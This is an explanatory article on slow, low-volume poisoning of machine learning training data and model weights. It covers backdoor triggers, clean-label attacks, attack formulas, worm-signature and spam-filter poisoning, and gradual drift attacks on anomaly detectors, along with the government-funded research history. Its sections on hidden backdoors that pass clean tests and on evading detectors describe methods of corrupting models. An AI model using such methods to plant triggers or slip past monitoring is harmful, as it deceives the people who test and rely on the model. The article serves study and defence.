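# Slow, low-volume poisoning of machine learning data and models, and the early government research on it

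## What is poisoning, and what makes it low and slow?

Poisoning is tampering with a machine learning model's training data or weights so that the finished model misbehaves. Ordinary hacking usually exploits a mistake in a program's code, but poisoning can work even when the code runs as intended, because the fault is in what the model has learned. Spam filters, malware scanners, image classifiers and chatbots all learn partly from data that outsiders can influence. Poisoning is "low and slow" when the attacker avoids notice by making each change small, spreading the changes over time, or having them take effect only rarely.

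### From data to weights

A bank with a fraud filter, for example, might hold records of millions of past card payments. Each record describes a payment with numbers (the amount, the hour, the distance from the cardholder's home, the type of shop) and labels it fraudulent or legitimate. A simple filter multiplies each of these numbers by another number, called a *weight*, then adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of fraud. The larger the weight on distance, the more a purchase's distance from home raises that probability.

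Training sets the weights automatically. It starts from arbitrary values, compares the filter's predictions with the labels, and combines the errors into a single number, the *loss*. It then repeatedly shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In a filter this simple, a payment with predicted fraud probability $p$, label $y$ (1 for fraud, 0 for legitimate) and feature value $x$ changes that feature's weight by $-\eta(p-y)x$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. For example, if a purchase at a gift-card shop ($x=1$) scored 0.8 but is labeled "legitimate", it lowers the gift-card weight by $0.8\eta$. If it had scored 0.05, the change would have been sixteen times smaller. Examples that contradict the model's predictions therefore change it most, and nothing in the procedure checks whether those examples are genuine or planted.

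Neural networks learn in the same way but have far more weights, sometimes hundreds of billions or more. Language models mostly don't need human labels, because the next word in a text serves as the right answer. In every case, the developer then tests the model on data held back from training and deploys it if the score is good enough. The weights determine the deployed model's decisions, so anyone who can influence the training data or edit the weights file directly can change those decisions.

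Influencing the data can be easy. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, give the example of a company that floods a customer with spam containing a competitor's name. The customer's filter learns to associate the name with spam and sends the competitor's real promotions to the junk folder. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, because the filter learns from the email it receives. According to the same article, attackers also have an opening when developers download data from the internet or outside vendors, start from models that strangers have trained, or pay a third party to do the whole training.

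### Poisoning and attacks on a finished model

The standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The taxonomy classifies attacks partly by the stage of a model's life at which they happen. Poisoning happens in the training stage, while the model is learning. An *evasion* attack happens in the deployment stage, when the model handles new inputs, and the attacker alters an input until the model gets it wrong, without changing the model itself.

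Stickers on a stop sign can fool a classifier through evasion or poisoning. In evasion, the attacker has to find a pattern that exploits a classifier trained on untampered data, and researchers have computed sticker patterns that make such a classifier misread the sign. To demonstrate poisoning, other researchers trained a classifier on doctored pictures in which a plain yellow sticker always appeared with the wrong label. Any sticker would have worked, because the doctored pictures trained the classifier to associate it with that label.

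Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a language model will read, also leaves the weights unchanged. Deleting the page or document ends the attack, but a poisoned model stays poisoned until somebody repairs or replaces it.

Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as an attack on the training stage, but they also count direct modification of an already trained model as model poisoning. This broader usage is the practical one, since a user who downloads a corrupted model has no reason to care when it was corrupted.

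### The kinds of poisoning

*Data poisoning* means adding, changing or relabelling training examples. The share of the training data that the attacker controls is the *poisoning rate*. *Model poisoning* means changing the weights, the architecture or the updates sent to a shared model, without going through the training data. Vassilev and colleagues place most model poisoning in supply chains, where a supplier hands over a doctored model, and in federated learning, where many participants train one model together by sending weight changes to a central server.

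Attackers also want different things. An *availability attack* makes the model worse in general. For example, the bank's filter might block so many honest customers that staff switch it off. Ordinary accuracy monitoring usually catches this kind of attack. It is also harder to carry out against neural networks than one might expect. In their longer survey, *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) judged it still unclear whether such attacks could seriously damage these networks in practice, because the known methods needed control of a large part of the training data. *Inverting gradient attacks makes powerful data poisoning* has since shown that as little as 1% poisoned data can reduce a network's accuracy to that of random guessing. But that demonstration assumed the worst case, which is far from the situation of an attacker who can't see inside the system.

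A *targeted attack* changes the output on chosen inputs and leaves the rest normal. For example, the filter works as usual except that it lets through one particular purchase. A *backdoor*, also called a Trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when a *trigger* is present. The trigger is an input feature such as a phrase, a patch of pixels or a situation. A backdoor can be reused on any input to which the attacker can add the trigger, while a targeted attack works only on the inputs that the attacker had in mind during training. However, a backdoor requires the attacker to act twice, once on the training data or the model and again at the moment of use.

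In a *clean-label attack*, every poisoned example carries a label that a human checker would accept. This restricts only the attacker's method, so it can be combined with any of the goals above. The spam example qualifies, since the messages really were spam. So would odd-looking purchases that a fraudster makes with his own card and never disputes, because "legitimate" is their true label. According to Vassilev and colleagues, clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned examples but require less capability from the attacker. Malware scanners are a natural target because anyone can submit a file to a sharing service, and antivirus software then labels it.

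### The attacker's problem as a formula

Cinà and colleagues' survey puts these goals into one mathematical form. In slightly condensed notation it reads

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; A(\theta^\star)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^\star\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}\cup\mathcal{D}_p^{\delta},\,\theta).$$

The right-hand side is the defender's ordinary training. $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean data, $\mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}$ is the attacker's examples after the alterations $\delta$, and $\theta$ is all the model's weights. The defender trains the model to minimise the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the clean and poisoned data together, which gives the weights $\theta^\star$. The left-hand side is the attacker's problem, which is to choose the alterations that make the objective $A$ as large as possible on the resulting model. $\Delta$ contains the alterations open to the attacker, such as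 changes too small for a person to see.

Only $A$ differs between the goals. Write $L(\mathcal{V},\theta^\star)$ for the model's error on a set $\mathcal{V}$ of clean examples. For an availability attack, $A$ is simply that error. For a targeted attack it is

$$A=-L(\mathcal{V},\theta^\star)-L(\mathcal{V}_t,\theta^\star),$$

where $\mathcal{V}_t$ holds the targets, labelled with the wrong answers that the attacker wants. A backdoor has the same two terms, with the trigger added to the inputs in $\mathcal{V}_t$. The first term deserves attention. It rewards the attacker for keeping the model *accurate* on everything else, so a good score on clean test data is part of what the attack aims at and cannot count as evidence against it.

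Solving this exactly is impractical for any model of interest. One reason is that the attacker needs a training run to find $\theta^\star$ before scoring each candidate $\delta$. An attacker who flips 10 labels out of 1,000 has about $2.6\times10^{23}$ possible sets to choose from, and finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows.

Following the slope works better than trying every option, when the alterations are continuous. At a minimum the gradient of the loss is zero, and differentiating that condition shows how the final weights respond to a change in the poison:

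$$\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\delta}=-H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta\,\partial\delta}.$$

Here $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column per weight. Early researchers used this method against support vector machines, an older and much smaller kind of classifier. For a network with ten million weights, $H$ has $10^{14}$ entries. Real training also stops near one of many possible minima, depending on the random start, so there is no single $\theta^\star$ to differentiate. In an availability attack, the two levels also conflict, because the defender lowers the error on one sample of data while the attacker raises it on another sample of the same kind. Finally, the attacker seldom has $\mathcal{D}$. Attackers usually collect similar data instead, train a stand-in model, and hope that poison made for the stand-in also works on the real one.

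None of this protects the defender much, because an attacker does not need the optimum. One shortcut, feature collision, drops the inner problem entirely. It looks for a small change $\delta$ to a harmless example $x$ that minimises

$$\lVert\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the target and $\phi$ is the network's internal description of an input. To a person $x+\delta$ still looks like $x$, while inside the network it sits next to $z$, and so $z$ picks up its label. The trick has a weakness that Cinà and colleagues point out: if the developer retrains $\phi$ as well, the two drift apart and the attack fails. Backdoors can be cheaper still. An attacker who settles on a fixed sticker as the trigger has no optimisation to do at all.

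If nobody can compute the worst attack, a defence that survives every attack in an experiment may still fail against a stronger one. A *certified defence* avoids this problem with a proof that no attack up to a stated size can change the output.

### Where "low and slow" comes from

"Low and slow" is a network security term. Before breaking into a network, an intruder often scans it by trying one port (a numbered entry point on a computer) after another to see which ones respond. The obvious way to detect a scan is to raise an alarm when the number of attempts per minute passes a threshold. An intruder who tries one port every ten minutes stays far below that threshold, though scanning 10,000 ports takes about ten weeks.

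Defenders of US military networks were already worried about related attacks in the late 1990s. *Analysis Techniques for Detecting Coordinated Attacks and Probes*, by Green, Marchette and colleagues, mostly at the Naval Surface Warfare Center and the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, describes coordinated probes against networks they protected. In February 2003 the security specialist Anton Chuvakin asked a mailing list, in *slow scans?*, how to detect "low and slow" scans that lasted hours or even months, possibly from several sources at once. He called a counting rule "pretty useless for truly slow scans" and wondered whether anybody really cared. *Detecting low-profile probes and novel denial-of-service attacks*, from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, deals with the same pattern, in which an attacker sends a few carefully crafted packets over an extended period. The phrase "low and slow"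 later came to include attacks that tie up a server with very slow, legitimate-looking traffic, as in Radware's *slow rate attack*.

In all of these, the defender monitors some quantity over a period of time, and the attacker keeps it below the threshold for detection. Machine learning has several such quantities, so "low and slow" has come to mean three different things. NIST's glossary has no entry for the phrase, and writers switch between the meanings. The fraud filter example can show how they differ.

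**Small steps over many training rounds.** Suppose the bank retrains its filter every week on recent payments, and the filter currently stops purchases above $400 at unfamiliar shops. A patient gang buys things at $410, then at $420, and disputes none of the purchases. If the limit rose by $10 each week in response, it would pass $900 within a year, though each version of the filter would differ little from the last. This attack requires a model that keeps learning. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues make the same distinction between a fixed dataset, where the poison has to be in place before training begins, and data that arrive in real time.

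**A tiny poisoning rate.** Now the bank trains its model once, on ten million payments, and the gang has planted a thousand of them. That is 0.01%, so an auditor who reads 500 random records has about a 5% chance of finding even one. All thousand could arrive on the same afternoon, so the attack doesn't have to be slow. Ideas of what counts as small have changed a lot. Cinà and colleagues' survey put anything up to 10% of the training set in its lowest bracket, while the researchers quoted in ZDNET's *The next big threat to AI might already be lurking* considered 0.01% of a large dataset enough to poison a model. A few examples can affect the model when they contain a feature that the clean data lack, because no clean example then counteracts their effect on that feature's weight.

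With **rare activation**, the filter approves any payment that combines a certain shop code with a certain number of cents, and otherwise works perfectly. If the combination turns up by chance once in ten million payments, a test on 100,000 payments has about a 1% chance of including it. Vassilev and colleagues' definition of a trojan requires the trigger to be rare in normal operation, because users would otherwise become suspicious. An attacker can also add this behaviour without poisoning any data, by editing the model's weights directly.

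An attack can be low and slow in one of these ways and conspicuous in the others, and a check for one may miss the rest. For example, comparing this week's filter with last January's might expose the creeping limit, but it would not reveal a backdoor that was already there in January.

### Two measurements

The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If the gang tries its shop-and-cents combination on 200 stolen cards and the filter approves 180 payments, the rate is 90%. This rate should be compared with the share a clean filter would approve. If a clean filter would have approved 120 of those payments anyway, the backdoor added only 60 approvals.

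Detection needs a different metric, the *ROC-AUC*. A detector for poisoned models typically gives each model a suspicion score, and its user chooses the threshold above which a model is flagged. A lower threshold catches more poisoned models but also flags more clean ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of poisoned models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The ROC-AUC is the area under this curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random poisoned model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For example, suppose two poisoned models score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a poisoned model with a clean one, and the detector scores the poisoned model higher in five of them, so its ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about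 0.83.

A detector with a high ROC-AUC can still work poorly in practice, because ROC-AUC doesn't account for how rare poisoned models are. For example, a detector that catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones performs respectably, but if one model in a thousand is poisoned, it will raise about 55 false alarms for every poisoned model it catches.

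## Where did the concern come from, and who paid for the first research?

Computer scientists first studied deliberately corrupted training examples in the 1980s, as a mathematical worst case. Security researchers took up the problem around 2006, because spammers and worm writers supply much of the data that automatic filters learn from. The US Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation (NSF) funded part of the early theory, while two of the first security papers list no sponsor.

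### Malicious errors in learning theory

In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of learning that theorists still use. A learning algorithm receives random examples and must find a rule that is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability its error is below some chosen level $e$. This definition assumed that every example was genuine, an assumption Valiant dropped in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985). There, each request for an example goes to an adversary with fixed probability $\beta$, and the adversary can return anything. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of the examples and the current state of the algorithm. Valiant suspected that learning under these conditions was "only feasible with very low error rates", meaning small values of $\beta$.

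Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, a paper whose preliminary version appeared in 1988, proved him right. They showed that no algorithm can guarantee an error below $e$ once the malicious share of the examples reaches

$$\beta=\frac{e}{1+e}.$$

For $e=5\%$ the limit is $0.05/1.05$, or about 4.8%. The result needs only a mild condition on the set of possible rules, and it holds however much data or computing time the algorithm has.

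The proof uses two situations in which the correct rules differ but the data look the same. Suppose a bank knows that fraud follows either rule A or rule B. Both rules flag foreign jewellery purchases and pass supermarket purchases. Rule A also flags gift cards and passes fuel, while rule B does the opposite.

Suppose rule A is correct, and 5% of frauds involve gift cards and the rest jewellery. The bank asks for 10,000 examples of fraud, and the adversary supplies 476 of them, all fuel purchases. Of the 9,524 genuine examples, 5%, or 476, are gift cards. The bank therefore sees 476 gift-card purchases, 476 fuel purchases and 9,048 jewellery purchases. If rule B is correct instead, and fuel makes up 5% of frauds, the adversary supplies 476 gift-card purchases and the bank sees exactly the same mixture. The adversary does the same with the examples of legitimate payments, but with gift cards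 and fuel swapped. The bank cannot tell from the data which rule is correct, so any rule it adopts will be wrong in at least one of the two cases, on at least 5% of the frauds or 5% of the legitimate payments. In general, the two mixtures are the same when $\beta=(1-\beta)e$, which gives the formula above.

Collecting more data doesn't help, since every new batch has the same mixture. Just below the limit, learning is possible but takes many examples. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gives a lower bound of order $e/\Delta^2+d/\Delta$ on the number of examples, where $\Delta$ is the distance below the limit and $d$ measures how rich the set of possible rules is. Ignoring constant factors, for $e=5\%$ the first term is 500 when the malicious share is one percentage point below the limit, and 50,000 when it is a tenth of a point below.

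The adversary's freedom to choose the bad examples matters far more than their number. In 1988, Angluin and Laird studied a milder model where each label flips independently with a fixed probability. For many sets of rules, an algorithm can tolerate any flipping rate below one half, so it may be able to learn despite 45% random noise but not 5% malicious noise. Theorists still work on this distinction, and *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) traces the study of adversarial noise back to Valiant.

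Kearns and Li also showed that if the malicious share is below $e/4$ (1.25% in the example), it is enough to pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, although finding that rule may take impractically long. They found that algorithms that learn from only one class of example tolerate much less malicious data. Take rules of the form "flag anything that has all of these features". If there are $n$ possible features and the algorithm sees only examples that should be flagged, the tolerable share is below $e/(n-1)$, which is 0.05% with 101 features and $e=5\%$.

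The theory concerns average error and gives no guarantee about any particular input, so 4.8% is not a safety margin. Kearns and Li note that an algorithm can in effect ignore examples that almost never occur, because these add a negligible amount to the error. A backdoor that activates on one payment in ten million would also add a negligible amount, so a model could contain one and still meet the theory's definition of success.

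### Worm signatures

Worms are programs that copy themselves between computers over a network. In the early 2000s, network defenders blocked them with *signatures*, patterns of bytes found in a worm's traffic. Experts wrote these by hand, typically hours or days after a worm appeared, and by then a fast worm could have spread widely. Several groups therefore built systems that extracted signatures automatically.

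Polygraph, which James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song published in 2005, dealt with worms that disguise each copy by encrypting it differently. Such a worm usually still has to contain a few fixed bytes to exploit the flaw in the software it attacks. Polygraph looked for those bytes by comparing a pool of suspicious messages with a pool of innocent ones. It could produce three types of signature. A *conjunction* signature matched any message that contained every byte string in a set, and a *token-subsequence* signature also required the strings to appear in a certain order. A *Bayes* signature gave each string a score and flagged messages whose total passed a threshold.

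The Polygraph paper reported that the system still worked when 80% of the suspicious pool was noise. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, pointed out that this noise was accidental. In their attack, each copy of the worm travels with one or two harmless fake messages, and the classifier puts them all in the suspicious pool.

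The fakes took advantage of how Polygraph grouped messages, which was to repeatedly merge the two groups whose shared bytes were rarest in innocent traffic. Each fake shared some random bytes with its own copy of the worm but had none of the bytes needed for the exploit. Polygraph therefore tended to pair each worm copy with its fake and build a signature from the meaningless bytes they shared. To mislead the Bayes signatures, the fakes also contained fragments of strings that occur in 5% to 20% of ordinary web requests. An innocent request containing one of these whole strings then matched many overlapping fragments and could score higher than the worm.

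Polygraph's software wasn't public, so Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version. They tested it with a simulated worm and 100,459 innocent web requests from a university network. In one test with ten worm copies and ten fakes, the highest threshold that still caught every copy also flagged 11.74% of the innocent requests. Any higher threshold missed every copy. They then ran the attack repeatedly on pools with five worm copies, using two different choices of strings, and counted how often Polygraph failed to produce a useful signature:

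| Signature type | Strings A, one fake per copy | Strings A, two fakes | Strings B, one fake per copy | Strings B, two fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% | 88.9% | 65% | 95% |
| Token-subsequence | 60.0% | 73.3% | 40% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three at once | 44.4% | 62.2% | 20% | 85% |

The last row matters most, because one working signature is enough to stop the worm. Perdisci and colleagues wrote that 50% noise, or one fake per copy, defeated Polygraph most of the time, but against all three types together the attack succeeded in 20 of 45 runs with one choice of strings and 4 of 20 with the other. Their claim holds with two fakes per copy. These poisoning rates are very high by later standards, though the pools were so small that the attacker needed only five or ten fake messages.

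An obvious defense against this attack is to keep the fakes out of the pool. A monitor on the attacked computer can check whether a message takes control of the software, and a harmless fake would fail that check. Newsome, Karp and Song made this point in *Paragraph*, later in 2006, and then showed that their own system was vulnerable even when every label was correct, to what would now count as a clean-label attack.

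The simplest version of the attack, the "dropped red herring", starts with a worm that carries 400 unnecessary features in every copy. Polygraph's conjunction signature is the set of features common to all copies, so it includes all 400. The attacker then leaves one feature out, and the signature no longer matches. Once the defenders update the signature, the attacker leaves out another. The signature misses every new copy until Polygraph has seen 400 samples.

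In a variant that needs no such coordination, each copy includes each of $\alpha$ unnecessary features with probability $p$. After $s$ samples, about $\alpha p^s$ of these features have appeared in every sample and so remain in the signature. The next copy has all of them with probability $p^{\alpha p^s}$, which means that the signature misses a share

$$F(s)=1-p^{\,\alpha p^{s}}$$

of new copies. With $\alpha=400$, $p=0.995$ and $s=100$, this comes to about 70%. A competing system called Hamsa missed only 5% under the same conditions, because it stopped adding features once its signature was specific enough.

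Newsome and colleagues estimated how many computers a worm would infect during the delay, given a million vulnerable computers and a learner monitoring 1,000 of the internet's roughly 4.3 billion addresses. They assumed, in the defenders' favor, that every update reached all defenders instantly. The worm infects about 0.1% of the remaining vulnerable computers for each sample the learner receives. An ordinary disguised worm, which Polygraph could identify after five samples, would infect 4,990 computers. With the dropped red herring, the worm would infect about 330,000 over 400 samples, since $1-0.999^{400}\approx0.33$. The random variant would infect 305,000.

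This involved no malicious errors, so Kearns and Li's limit doesn't apply. Their theorem is about error on the distribution that produced the genuine training examples, and a worm's author can change that distribution after training.

The red herrings didn't work against Bayes signatures, because Polygraph set the threshold by the scores of innocent traffic, but Newsome and colleagues devised another attack. Suppose ten features occur together in 5% of innocent requests, and each copy of the worm includes three of the ten at random. Each feature is then six times as common in worm traffic (30%) as in innocent traffic (5%). An innocent request with all ten gets a score of $6^{10}$, about 60 million. If the worm's essential bytes occur in one innocent request in 10,000, a worm copy scores only $6^3\times10{,}000$, about 2.2 million. The defenders must either block 5% of their legitimate traffic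 or let every copy through, and more samples won't help. By picking the features carefully, an attacker could even decide which type of legitimate traffic gets blocked.

Polygraph's designers had suggested protecting the innocent pool by using old traffic, recorded before anyone knew of the flaw. Newsome and colleagues noted that a patient attacker could get around this by sending harmless messages with invented features before having any flaw to exploit, then including those features in the worm later. This is an early description of low and slow poisoning, although their analysis was only theoretical.

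Both groups concluded that defenders needed to examine what a message does to the software, because byte patterns alone were too easy to manipulate. Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) then returned to theory in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*. The slides of their talk, posted later as *Limits of Learning-based Signature*, describe lower bounds on how quickly any pattern-extracting algorithm of this type can find the right signature when an adversary interferes.

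### A taxonomy, a spam filter and a gradient

While these attacks were appearing, Marco Barreno, Blaine Nelson and three colleagues tried to organise the subject in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). Newsome and colleagues describe their own work as the more concrete of the two, since Barreno's group offered a general framework and analysed a hypothetical outlier detector. The framework has lasted better than any of the individual attacks. It classifies an attack by three properties:

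- **Influence.** A *causative* attack changes the training data, while an *exploratory* attack only probes or deceives the finished model. Poisoning is causative.
- **Specificity.** The attacker may care about particular inputs or about errors in general.
- **Security violation.** An *integrity* violation lets something harmful past the system. An *availability* violation causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.

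The red herring attack is a causative integrity attack because it is meant to get the worm past the filter. An attacker who used nearly the same technique to block 5% of a network's legitimate traffic would be carrying out an availability attack. Cinà and colleagues still used the last two distinctions in 2022, and added privacy to the things an attacker may violate.

In 2008, Nelson and colleagues in the Berkeley group attacked SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022) describes a method similar to the one used by the company that buried its competitor's promotions, except that the attacker pads the spam with ordinary words. Qiu classifies this as label flipping, but "clean-label" fits better because the messages really are spam.

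A few messages can be enough to corrupt a spam filter's rating of a word, especially if the word is rare. Suppose a simplified filter has trained on 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and rates each word from 0 to 1 by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. The word "subpoena" occurs in ten legitimate messages and no spam, so its rating is 0. If an attacker adds 100 spam messages containing the word, about 1% of the training data, it occurs in about 2% of spam and 0.2% of legitimate mail, and its rating rises to 0.91. If those 100 messages also contain "invoice", which was already in 200 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, its rating rises only from 0.20 to 0.42.

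An attacker can add a very large vocabulary to spam to disrupt all of the victim's mail, or add the words expected in one particular message to block only that message. Newsome and colleagues, who had suggested a similar attack on spam filters, thought that tailoring it to one user would probably work but wouldn't be worthwhile for an ordinary spammer. They considered it more plausible to target the jargon of a profession, or the vocabulary of job offers, where losing a message matters enough that users might hesitate to mark such spam at all. Qiu calls the SpamBayes attacks "mostly hypothetical" and asks whether the same messages would work against other filters.

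One defence from this period, Reject On Negative Impact, measures how each training example affects the model's accuracy and discards examples that significantly reduce it. This is a sensible check against messages filled with dictionary words. Qiu notes that it is much weaker against targeted attacks, because these barely affect overall accuracy.

All of these attacks required someone to understand the weaknesses of a particular filter. In 2012 Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov replaced much of that understanding with calculation. They attacked the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest possible margin between them. Only the examples on the margin or on the wrong side of it determine the boundary's position, so a single new example can move it.

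They used the gradient method from the previous section, shifting one poisoned example step by step and retraining the model each time. This was practical because how the boundary responds depends on fairly few examples. Qiu classes the attack as indiscriminate and white-box, meaning that it aims to cause errors in general and assumes the attacker knows both the training data and the learning algorithm. Few real attackers know that much, but the method was still useful to defenders, who could now search systematically for damaging examples instead of testing only the tricks they had thought of.

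### Who paid, and for what?

On the first page of their paper, Kearns and Li acknowledge grants from the Office of Naval Research and the NSF, along with a scholarship from AT&T Bell Laboratories. So American public money, some of it from the Navy, was supporting research on malicious training data by the late 1980s. The Navy grant doesn't mean the Navy was worried about poisoning. The dangers Kearns and Li mention are a careless teacher training an expert system, unreliable communication equipment and faulty hardware. They introduced an adversary because they didn't want to assume that errors would follow a simple pattern, and a guarantee that holds against an adversary also holds for accidental errors.

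Neither of the 2006 worm papers acknowledges a sponsor. Their practical aim was to protect servers and networks from worms that spread faster than people could write signatures, and the learning algorithm mattered as part of that defence. Hardly anyone was yet asking what poisoning might do to a system that approves loans or identifies targets.

Research remained sparse for years afterwards. Qiu searched Google Scholar for papers with "poison attack machine learning" in the title or abstract and found none for 2013, one for 2014, none for 2015 or 2016, nine for 2018 and 22 for 2021. This keyword search misses a lot of work, including the worm papers, which used the terms "noise injection" and "training maliciously". Qiu's conclusion that related work only began to appear in 2014 is therefore wrong by at least eight years, but the later growth is plausible.

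The early attacks also had a narrower purpose than the ones that worry people now. Most made a security filter miss a whole class of threats or block so much legitimate traffic that its owners would notice. Some work considered gradual change, including the patient attacker of Newsome and colleagues and, a few years later, attacks on network-traffic anomaly detectors. But nobody in this early work tried to build a model that passed every ordinary test and misbehaved only when a secret trigger appeared. The classifiers were small and their owners trained them on their own data, so they had little reason to ask whether a finished model from a stranger was safe. BadNets raised that question for neural networks in 2017, and in 2019 the US defence research agency DARPA launched GARD, a programme on defending machine learning against deception.

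## How can small changes over many training rounds move a model?

An attacker can move a model a long way in small steps if the model keeps retraining on incoming data and uses its current state to filter that data. Each poisoned input that passes the filter also shifts it, so the next input can be slightly more extreme. The total shift depends mainly on how quickly old data loses its influence on the model and how much clean data arrives alongside the poison.

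### A detector that follows its data

The clearest analysis, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), examines a very simple detector that protects a web server by comparing each request with the average of earlier ones. The detector represents each request as a point whose position depends on the short byte strings in the request. If the point lies within a distance $r$ of the average, the detector accepts the request and adds it to the average. Otherwise it raises an alarm.

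Suppose an attacker has an exploit that lies outside this radius. He can't change the stored data, but anyone can send requests to a web server. He sends harmless requests that lie on the edge, on the side facing the exploit. Kloft and Laskov assumed that he knows the current average, because he can estimate it by watching the same traffic.

If the detector averages a fixed number $n$ of points, each new point has weight $1/n$. A poisoned point on the edge is a distance $r$ from the centre, so it moves the centre by $r/n$. The edge moves by the same amount, which lets the attacker place the next point slightly further out. After $m$ poisoned points, the centre has moved $mr/n$. This is exact if each new point replaces a point at the current centre, and true on average if it replaces a random old point.

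If the detector never discards anything, the $k$-th poisoned point has a weight of only $1/(n+k)$, and the total shift is

$$r\left(\frac{1}{n+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{n+m}\right)\approx r\ln\!\left(1+\frac{m}{n}\right).$$

To move the centre by $D$ radii, the attacker therefore needs $nD$ points against a fixed window and about $n(e^D-1)$ against a growing one. For a detector that starts with 1,000 points, this gives:

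| Shift, in radii | Poisoned points, fixed window | Poisoned points, growing window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 180 | 197 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 6,389 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 147,413 |

Nelson and Joseph analysed the growing window in 2006 and concluded that the attacker's work grows exponentially. Kloft and Laskov objected that a detector that never discards old data can't adapt to legitimate changes in traffic, which is the reason for retraining it. The exponential growth also matters less in practice than the bottom row suggests. The 20 types of exploit in Kloft and Laskov's tests lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii beyond the edge, where the two windows offer almost the same protection.

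They also tried discarding whichever old point was nearest to the new one. In simulations the attack still progressed linearly, even though poisoned points could replace each other. With high-dimensional data, it moved faster than against the simple fixed window. They then repeated the attack with real web requests from a German research institute and exploits from a standard penetration-testing toolkit. With a window of 250 requests, the attacker had to replace at most 35% of them, or about 88, before the detector accepted the exploit.

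### Honest traffic pulls the other way

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. Now suppose he supplies a share $v$ of them, and the honest requests still have the same average as before the attack. Each poisoned point pushes the centre outward by $r/n$. Once the centre has drifted a distance $d$, each honest point pulls it back by $d/n$ on average. The drift stops when the two balance:

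$$v\,r=(1-v)\,d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=r\,\frac{v}{1-v}.$$

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.05 radii, one with half the traffic can move it by one radius, and one with two thirds can move it by two. Attacking for longer does not move the centre past these limits. With a window of 1,000 and a 5% share, the centre gets 94% of the way to the limit within 3,000 requests and then barely moves.

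Kloft and Laskov used this formula to calculate the share of traffic each exploit would require. They summarise the results as 5 to 20%, though the individual values range only from 5.5% to 15.2%. For the exploit requiring 15.2%, a simulated attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, as the formula predicted. It's much harder for an attacker to supply 15% of the traffic on a busy site than on one that gets a few hundred requests a day.

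The protection depends on the detector accepting honest requests. As the centre moves, honest requests on the far side start to fall outside the radius, and the detector discards them as anomalies, although they would have pulled the centre back the most. If 100 of 1,000 requests are poisoned and the detector rejects half of the honest ones, poisoned requests rise from 10% to 18% of the data it learns from.

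Kloft and Laskov included this effect in a second bound. If the detector wrongly rejects at most a share $\alpha$ of honest requests, the average drift is at most

$$r\,\frac{v+\alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}.$$

For $v=10\%$, this is 0.11 radii when $\alpha=0$ and 0.12 when $\alpha=0.5\%$, but 0.59 when $\alpha=30\%$. Their remedy is to stop the learning and restore a safe earlier state whenever the false-alarm rate exceeds a threshold, which they set at 0.5% for their data. To estimate that rate, the operator could hold new data for, say, 24 hours before training on it. The operator would need some way to tell false alarms from real ones, and the original formula also assumes that honest traffic isn't changing on its own. The German research ministry, the German Academic Exchange Service and the European Union supported this work, so American agencies weren't the only public funders of early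 poisoning research.

### The boiling frog

Researchers at Berkeley and Intel had already tried gradual poisoning on recorded traffic from Abilene, a real backbone network with 12 main nodes (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*). The data gave the average volume of traffic on 54 links over five-minute intervals, or 2,016 measurements per link each week.

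The detector they attacked uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Traffic on the 54 links tends to rise and fall together, so four directions account for most of the normal variation. The detector subtracts the part of each measurement that these directions explain and raises an alarm if the remainder is large. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic, usually leaves a large remainder because it raises the volume along only one route.

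The attacker controls one node and wants to send such a flood along a particular route undetected. Beforehand, he sends varying amounts of meaningless traffic, or "chaff", along the same route. The retrained detector then treats variation along that route as normal. When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. Chaff that increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 4% doubled that rate, and chaff that increased it by 10% raised the rate to 24%. These figures are for an attacker who sends more chaff when the node is already busy, which worked better than choosing the amounts at random.

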